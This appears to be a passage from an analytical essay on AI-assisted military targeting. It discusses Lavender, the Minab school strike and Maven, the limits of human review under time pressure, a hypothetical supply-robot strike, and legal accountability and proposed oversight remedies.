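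At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. The check he described could reveal that the system had marked a woman by mistake, but not that it had wrongly marked a man as a militant. If his account is accurate, he was in the loop but exercised almost no judgement about who was a lawful target.

The army denied this, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both accounts may be partly true, because officers under pressure can ignore a rule requiring independent examination. Human Rights Watch notes in *addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) that it has documented Israel's use of automated tools in Gaza, some of them based on AI. This supports the claim that such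 tools were in use, but it doesn't show how long officers spent on each name.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times.

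The Pentagon has investigated the strike since March but does not appear to have released its report. In October, Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what the public knows about the inquiry therefore comes from officials who worked on it and spoke to Bloomberg anonymously.

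They described several smaller failures and no single disastrous decision. The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that walls separated it from the compound by about 2017, and a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and play markings on the ground. An American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which continued to list the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

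The attack plan also left little time to notice the mistake. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, and the team at Central Command, which carried out the strike, had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and it is unclear whether a review would have caught the error.

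A United Nations fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion in September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found American forces had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had failed to verify it adequately. The mission called this reckless, not merely negligent. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which would rule out a stray missile. The State Department rejected the findings, which are not legally binding.

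The two accounts differ over why the building was on the list. The officials stressed an outdated classification, while the mission pointed to intelligence about a commander. Both could be true, and in either case a fresh look at the site might have raised doubts, because the mission found that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian.

#### The part that AI played

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that AI tools were helping American forces in the campaign sift through vast amounts of data in seconds, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives then asked Hegseth whether the Maven Smart System had identified the school as a target, and whether a person had verified the target. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders and helps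 them plan strikes.

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that staff fed the site into Maven with its outdated classification, along with other possible targets, and that it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Work on the target lists took minutes instead of hours. The officials also said that some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

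On this account, the site had been misclassified for years before it entered Maven. The public evidence gives some support to the claim that people relied on the software for a check it did not perform, though this claim rests on anonymous descriptions of an unpublished report. The evidence does not show that AI mistook the school for a military building, or that the strike would not have happened without AI.

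Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones, according to a CNN story carried by ABC17 News. That may well be true of Minab, but the site went through a process that traditionally includes analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, and whatever approval it received did not prevent the harm to the school.

Witnesses told a hearing of the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts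 Boston. None of them represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so their testimony is better treated as expert opinion about a general danger than as evidence of what happened in Minab.

### Forty-five seconds for each target

Suppose software sends one reviewer 80 recommendations an hour. The reviewer has 45 seconds for each, provided they never stop for a phone call or a break. If a proper check takes ten minutes, it would take 14 reviewers to keep up.

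Sorting the cases by difficulty helps only a little. If 60 of the 80 are easy and take 30 seconds each, they take half the hour. That leaves 90 seconds for each of the other 20, which is still very little time to assess a house with an unknown number of people inside.

Schogol reports a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, that American forces in the Iran campaign used AI to deliver more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. That is about 21 targets an hour. A single reviewer working around the clock would have had just under three minutes for each target, while ten teams working in parallel would have had almost half an hour. But staff can prepare targets long before a war begins, so the rate of strikes doesn't show how quickly the targets were reviewed. Nobody outside the military knows how many people reviewed them or for how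 long.

The more accurate the software, the harder it is to tell whether its reviewers are paying attention. Suppose a reviewer sees 640 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, and 2 per cent of them, about 13, are wrong. A reviewer who approved all 640 without reading them would be right 98 per cent of the time, and might never learn which strikes were mistakes. Careful reviewers would also approve most of the recommendations, so a high rate of agreement with the software does not show whether reviewers are exercising judgement.

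An army could test whether reviewers exercise judgement by planting recommendations that it knows to be wrong and counting how many they reject. Airports test X-ray screeners similarly, by inserting false images of weapons into luggage scans. In targeting, the software would have to withdraw each planted case before anyone could act on it.

### When approval counts as judgement

The definition of human judgement already includes knowledge, time and the power to refuse. These conditions make that definition more practical and add two ways for an outsider to check whether anyone is exercising judgement.

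| Condition | What would satisfy it | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate information | The approver can open recent images and original reports | Everything on the screen comes from one old record |
| Knowledge of the software | The approver knows which checks it performs | Staff expect warnings that it was not built to give |
| Enough time | Hard cases get longer, and the queue waits | A tank in a field and a house in a town get the same 45 seconds |
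| Power to refuse | A rejection stops the strike and does not harm the officer's career | Superiors treat the number of approvals as a measure of output |
| Reasons | The approver can explain why the target is lawful without citing the recommendation | The only explanation is that the system proposed it |
| Tested attention | The approver rejects most planted errors | Nobody has measured how many get through |

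If the officials' account of Minab is right, the reviewers did not know enough about the software, and they probably lacked separate information too. More time would have helped only if they had used it to check sources other than the outdated record, which listed the school as belonging to the Revolutionary Guard.

Davidovic's objection would remain wherever software agents decide what the approver gets to see, although access to the original reports would weaken it.

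The conditions are demanding, and an army at war will be tempted to waive them to act faster. It has less excuse for doing so when the targets are fixed and the staff have had years to study them, as they did in Minab.

### Software that looks for reasons not to strike

AI could also improve human judgement by finding information that people miss. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Schogol that his staff often left information unused because they had too few analysts. In principle, if software had had access to both systems, it could have connected the 2019 remarks about Minab to the target list in seconds.

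After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target. The Los Angeles Times cites a person familiar with the work, who said the new functions had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but it is one anonymous remark with no figures for missed errors or false alarms.

The need for such checks will be greatest in a large war. The Pentagon meant its plan for reducing civilian harm to work in such a war. But *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) reports that the retired general David Deptula doubts that methods built for counter-insurgency would suit the pace and scale of a conflict with China. If human reviewers can't keep up with thousands of targets, some targets may go unchecked unless the checks are automated.

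Reviewers may look less carefully once they know that software is checking too. In the shift with 640 recommendations and about 13 errors, suppose that the reviewer alone would catch half the errors. The effect of adding a software check depends on how good the check is and how much less carefully the reviewer looks. All the rates in the table are invented.

| Arrangement | Share of errors the reviewer catches | Share of errors the software catches | Wrong strikes approved per shift |
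|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 50 per cent | None | 6.4 |
| Good check, careful reviewer | 50 per cent | 60 per cent | 2.6 |
| Good check, relaxed reviewer | 10 per cent | 60 per cent | 4.6 |
| Weak check, careful reviewer | 50 per cent | 30 per cent | 4.5 |
| Weak check, relaxed reviewer | 10 per cent | 30 per cent | 8.1 |

A good software check saves lives even if the human reviewer nearly stops paying attention, although most of the remaining scrutiny is then automated. A weak check can be worse than none. The Central Command staff who expected Maven to flag stale intelligence may have been even worse off, because they seem to have relied on a check that did not exist.

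The table also depends on the assumption that the person and the software miss different errors. If both rely on the same outdated database, they will tend to miss the same ones, and the second check will add little. A check that compared each target with new satellite images would be more useful than one that searched the old records again.

Armies could try to keep reviewers alert by making them record their own view before the software shows its recommendation. This would at least show how often reviewers change their minds after seeing it. It probably wouldn't be enough by itself, because participants in Holbrook's experiments also answered before hearing the robot's answer, and most still changed theirs when the robot disagreed.

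## Who is accountable when autonomy spreads step by step?

If an officer's approval means little, an inquiry into a wrongful strike also has to look at the people who decided what the officer would see. Where an army has added autonomy one function at a time, there may be many such people, and each may have made a sensible decision about something that wasn't a weapon. The law and military discipline can hold some of them accountable, but no public American rule seems to make anyone responsible for the combined effect of their decisions.

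Reviewers usually look at one system at a time. One office tests the vehicle, another approves its radio link, and senior officials review a weapon if it selects its own targets. Tan points out that autonomy may come to exist mainly in a network of connected machines, which would strain policies written for single weapon systems. Reviewers also tend to compare a new version with the last one. If five upgrades in a row each removed a fifth of the remaining human checks, about a third of the original checks would be left, and nobody would have approved the total reduction.

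### Air defence, one upgrade at a time

Autonomy has already spread in a similar way through air defence. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued the automated functions of 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated, and traced how upgrades changed the crews' work. Over several decades, operators went from controlling the weapons to supervising them. Bode and Watts call the remaining role minimal but impossibly complex. An operator may have little to do until an alarm sounds, and then have only seconds to judge whether the system has misidentified an aircraft.

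They argue that this practice became an unspoken standard for how much human control is enough, though no one openly decided to adopt it. Specialists recognised the problem, and the Army Research Laboratory published a study of how automation had changed the operators' role. Armed forces adjusted some of their tactics but did not reconsider whether to keep automating. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, wrote that the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome seem to remain under meaningful human control.

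The catalogue relies on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and the detailed case studies cover systems that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. These cases can show how supervision fails, but not how often it fails or whether crews with less automation would have done better. The causes are also hard to separate. The Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American jet in 2003, and Hawley, who studied the system, attributes those losses to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

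In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Bode and Watts treat this as a failure of human control over an automated system, but former deputy defense secretary Robert Work blames the mental overload of the ship's commanders. In CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), he suggests that better software for combining data might have prevented it. Both readings may be right, which would help explain why the operator's role keeps shrinking, since automating more of a partly automated system looks like the obvious fix when people can't keep up with it.

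Armed forces do sometimes refuse to field an autonomous weapon. According to Work, the US developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System after the 1991 Gulf War, a loitering munition designed to search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders rejected it because they feared it would hit the wrong things, especially on longer or wider searches. They could refuse because it was a single weapon that needed their approval. A supply robot that gradually becomes part of targeting may never come to them for a decision.

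### From a supply robot to a strike

In a hypothetical case, an American brigade uses ground robots to carry water and ammunition. Soldiers first drive them by video link, and later the robots follow routes by themselves. After ambushes destroy several robots, supply units ask for software that detects hazards, including armed vehicles. Engineers set it to over-report, because a false alarm leads to a five-minute detour and a missed hazard may lead to the loss of a robot.

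The detector performs well for a supply robot, recognising nearly every armed vehicle and wrongly flagging 2 per cent of harmless ones. On a road with 1,000 harmless vehicles and 10 armed ones, it raises about 30 alerts, of which about 20 are wrong.

The robots then start reporting their sightings to a shared map so other drivers can avoid trouble. The map has no field for a confidence score, so every alert appears as a plain icon. Months later, the division (the brigade's parent formation) switches on software that ranks the icons for attack. The software gives a high rank to a "mortar carrier" that two robots reported separately. Both robots use the same detector, and both mistook irrigation pipes on a farmer's pickup for a mortar. An officer sees a target with two sources, checks that there are no houses nearby and approves the strike, which kills the farmer.

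| Change | Who approved it | Which review applied | What that person could foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers drive the robot remotely | The Army's programme manager | Vehicle safety tests, but not the directive on autonomy in weapons, which leaves out unarmed platforms | A robot stuck in a ditch or hitting a pedestrian |
| The robot follows routes alone | The same manager | More driving tests | Collisions with nobody at the controls |
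| It detects hazards | The same manager, at the supply units' request | Tests of how many hazards it misses | Needless detours |
| It reports sightings to a shared map | The brigade's communications officer | Checks on network security and data formats | Drivers avoiding safe roads and, with some thought, intelligence staff using the map |
| The map's software ranks sightings for attack | A staff officer at the division | Performance checks on AI software, and non-binding guidance on responsible AI | A wrong sighting leading to a strike |
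| The brigade strikes a target from the list | The officer on duty | The law-of-war duty to verify targets | Some wrong sightings, but not two wrong for every one right |

On the day of the strike, the robot was running the same software as when a false alarm caused only a detour. Under the test for borderline functions, its sightings became part of targeting when the ranking software began to use them, and no review of the robot would have revealed that.

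Some of these people are easier to excuse than others. The programme manager had little reason to think about air strikes when approving a hazard detector. The division's staff officer used reports meant for drivers as grounds for attack, and could have learned how the engineers had set the detector by calling the programme office once. The case is therefore not a pure responsibility gap, although an inquiry that began with the strike might take a long time to reach the staff officer.

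The Pentagon is building the kind of network that would make the last two changes easy. In June 2026 it announced new AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting, according to NDTV. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, described an "interoperable network of AI agents" that would keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision. An officer also made the final decision in the hypothetical case, but with the wrong information.

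### Has anyone committed a crime?

Command responsibility might offer a way to hold the commander accountable, because it covers commanders who should have known about their subordinates' crimes as well as those who knew. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, applies it to forces under a military commander's effective control. The United States has not joined the court but recognises a similar doctrine. A prosecutor could argue that the brigade commander should have known about the false alarms, because they were in a test report she could have asked for.

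But command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. The robot can't commit one, and the officer who approved the strike honestly believed that the pickup was carrying a mortar. The programme manager was never under the brigade commander's control. Tan has a similar doubt about the drone swarm that arrives after the tanks have scattered. If the swarm broke the law, it is unclear whether or how command responsibility would apply to the commander who approved the original target.

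Earlier warnings would change the answer. Suppose the software had already led to strikes on three farm vehicles, and officers kept approving its targets without asking why. A court might then find them reckless, and a commander who knew about the earlier strikes and did nothing would face serious legal risk.

A prosecutor could also charge people for their own conduct. The Future of Life Institute's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*, an article about Peter Asaro's work on liability for autonomous systems, says that a war crimes conviction requires proof of intention. This is slightly too simple. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, though the International Criminal Court generally requires more. Nobody in the case intended to kill a civilian. The staff officer was careless about where the data came from, but this falls well short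 of knowingly accepting that civilians would die.

Military discipline has a lower threshold, because an army can punish carelessness without proving intent. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. US Central Command's investigation found that some of those involved had broken the law of war. General Joseph Votel, who then led the command, said the strike was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. About 16 people received administrative punishments such as reprimands, and none faced criminal charges. Something similar would probably happen after the farmer's death. But an army decides for itself whom to investigate, and it may look no further than the unit that fired.

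### Claims against the state and the makers

A claim against the state avoids much of this difficulty. Under international law, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, so the farmer's family would not have to identify which official caused his death. They would still have to show that the strike broke the law, and international lawyers disagree about whether an honest, reasonable mistake excuses a state. That disagreement is harder to settle here because the officer's mistake was arguably reasonable, but the army had the test report that would have exposed it.

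Families also usually can't sue a foreign state over its military operations, so they depend on their own government to act for them. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over Flight 655 in 1989. The two governments settled in 1996, almost eight years after the deaths, and the United States agreed to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability. Few governments would pursue a case for that long over the death of one farmer.

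Relatives of passengers on the same flight also sued the American government and the companies that built the ship's Aegis combat system, alleging defects in its design. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected both claims because they arose from combat. Asaro likewise concludes that the US military could sue the supplier of a bad system, but someone whom that system wrongly targeted has no real recourse.

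The army would struggle to sue anyone over the farmer. The robot's maker delivered the cautious hazard detector the army had asked for. The map's maker could reply, as Palantir did after the Minab strike, that it isn't responsible for the data. The fault lay in how the army connected two products that each worked as specified.

In 2016, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that autonomous weapons may do things that look like war crimes without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. She proposed a new remedy that would make states pay for such "war torts", by analogy with the civil law on industrial accidents. Her proposal does not require proof that any individual was guilty, so it would work well if a weapon had selected the farmer by itself. It fits the supply-robot case badly because a person approved the strike and no machine involved was an autonomous weapon.

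Crootof broadened the idea in 2022 so that states would pay for civilian harm in war whether or not the act that caused it was lawful. The farmer's family would then have a claim. A state that had to pay every time would also have a reason to find out which change in the system caused the harm. The main obstacle is that governments would have to agree to the scheme, and those that fight most would pay most. A rich state might also treat the payments as an ordinary cost of war. Even if the scheme worked, it would compensate families without establishing which officials had behaved badly.

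### Many hands and the nearest operator

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of saying who is morally responsible for a result when many officials contribute to the decision. In the supply-robot case, the farmer would have lived if any one of the hazard detector, the link to the map, the ranking software or the final approval had been missing. All four were necessary, so identifying the causes of his death doesn't show who deserves the most blame.

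Miller's account of joint responsibility helps only partly, because it requires a shared end for joint action. The programme manager wanted to deliver water and shared no end with the officer who approved the strike. But Miller also holds people jointly responsible for omissions, and he would allow a court to hold a whole unit criminally liable when many of its members each contributed a little to a very bad outcome. The court could include members who only failed to stop or report what others were doing, and it would punish commanders more heavily.

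But Miller bases the unit's guilt on the responsibility of its members, so it can't fill a gap in responsibility where no member was at fault. He also holds that people are to blame for failing in a duty only if they already had it. Nobody in the brigade or the programme office had the job of asking what the robots' sightings were for. The most useful thing an army could do about the problem of many hands is therefore to assign that job before anyone dies.

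If nobody is accountable, blame may settle on the nearest human operator. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system.

One of her main cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, and workers had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier. Nothing in the control room showed that they were closed. The operators also could not directly measure the cooling water in a crucial tank and had to infer it from another tank. This misled them into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored repeated trouble with the plant's filters and had cut corners on testing valves.

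Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, but she objects that people judged them as if they had been in control. She also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they don't show how often it occurs. Expert reports on Three Mile Island also eventually gave a fuller account.

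The officer who approved the strike on the farmer is in much the same position as the plant's operators. Her screen showed two sources when there was only one, just as the control room showed plenty of water when there was too little. In the 2026 delivery-drone experiment, people with only one possible action felt less responsible for a crash. Automation could therefore make operators feel less responsible without reducing the blame they could face.

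### What the GAO found

A well-staffed oversight office might have noticed that the division was using drivers' warnings to choose targets, but the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. The October survey of ten AI projects by the GAO, Congress's auditor, found that four projects had requirements that did not match the responsible-AI tenets, and that three officials did not know whether monitoring would continue. Six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations, according to KJZZ.

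The GAO's department-wide findings are more informative than its small survey. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI remained unfinished in April 2026. A working council of different parts of the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four of those parts told the GAO that they had problems during that time that more collaboration might have eased.

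The council matters here because problems like the one with the supply robots arise between offices. It still had no charter setting out its members' duties or how often it should meet. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the Pentagon had also not carried out an earlier recommendation to define each organisation's duties when they collaborate on AI. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's advice to write a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but it had done neither by 22 October. Officials had already told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a reorganisation.

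Better monitoring of each project might not have saved the farmer. The detector worked as well on the day of the strike as it had in tests, so a monitor watching only its error rate would have seen nothing wrong. Someone needed to compare the attack list with what was on the road.

### Commanders already answer for their units

Many officers would say this overcomplicates a simple matter. US Army regulations hold commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do. If a brigade kills a farmer, its commander is accountable, whether the mistake began with a tired scout or a robot. Her superiors can remove her without proving a crime or tracing the error through six offices.

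Work's principles build on this tradition. They hold that a responsible human chain of command must govern every use of force, and that people must take responsibility for any uncertainty about how a weapon will behave. Under them, accountability does not require a person to supervise each step. Work gives the example of an American bomb that releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle within seconds. Supervising them individually would take 40 operators.

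This reply is strong, though limited. It ensures that someone always has to explain, and it gives commanders a reason to ask awkward questions before they accept new software. A brigade commander who can't find out where the icons on her map come from can refuse to use them as grounds for a strike.

But Work also requires anyone who authorises a weapon to have enough information about its expected performance, the target and the surroundings. In the supply-robot case, that information stayed in the programme office, which the brigade commander doesn't control. Removing her would not make the programme office describe its detector's limits more clearly, or make the division ask about them. If she had asked and received a misleading answer, she too would be a moral crumple zone, at a higher rank. She needs to be accountable, but so do the people who supply her software.

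### Remedies and their costs

Naming an owner for each delegated function would do most to close the accountability gap. The owner of the hazard detector would have to approve every new use of its sightings, including uses by other units, and could switch off the feed. At a hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon said that the Pentagon "often struggles with too little clarity in who is responsible for what". The Pentagon has taken a step towards fixing this for vehicles. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems. The map software in the case would probably fall outside that manager's remit, because it isn't a vehicle.

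Ownership takes time and staff, and it lapses easily when officers change posts every few years. It can also go wrong in the way Elish describes, because an owner with no power to refuse a new use would just be the person the army had chosen in advance to blame.

A new review after software changes is a more familiar safeguard, and the directive already requires one for autonomous weapons when the changes are large enough. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 covers other software. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and that developers remain fully accountable for the code. Each part of the department must also assess the risks of every AI-enabled capability for its particular use and monitor its performance in operation.

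The requirement to consider the particular use is the most helpful part, because the danger to the farmer came from a new use of old code. An army should therefore require a review whenever another system starts to rely on a function's output, even if nobody has changed the function.

If an army has 40 such functions, updates each one monthly and spends two working days on each review, it needs 960 working days a year, or about four full-time reviewers. An army could afford that in peacetime, although it is more people than the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had in February. The delay may be a bigger problem than the salaries. When Russia changes its jamming, a Ukrainian unit can't leave its robots stranded for two days waiting for a review. Armies could allow urgent fixes to driving immediately and require review only for changes that affect what other systems receive.

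A quicker option would be to test the whole chain at once. Testers could enter a false sighting of a harmless pickup truck at the robot's end, track how far it got towards the attack list, and withdraw it before anyone acted on it. The test would take an afternoon, and in the hypothetical case it would probably have revealed the missing confidence scores.

Decision logs help mainly after a death. The new instruction requires software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. An inquiry into the farmer's death would need more, including the original image, the detector's confidence, a record that both reports came from the same software, and the name of whoever switched on the ranking. Sending this over a jammed radio link would be slow, and if a robot stored it, the enemy could gain valuable intelligence by capturing the robot.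 Armies also tend to classify such records, so the farmer's family might never see them.

Limits on place, time and target type work without anyone having to trace blame. Work notes that the US has long restricted its autonomous weapons, such as the CAPTOR mine, in these ways. The division could have barred strikes based on robot sightings near farms, deleted sightings after half an hour, and accepted as targets only tanks and other vehicles that civilians don't drive. Either the first or the third rule would have saved the farmer.

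Such limits also protect some real enemies. A mortar crew that learned the rules could avoid attack by driving a pickup through farmland, and commanders under fire would press to relax the limits. Each change might be small and sensible, so the limits can weaken gradually, as human control did in air defence. An army could slow this by requiring the function's named owner to approve each exception in writing and to compare the current rules with both last month's and the original ones.
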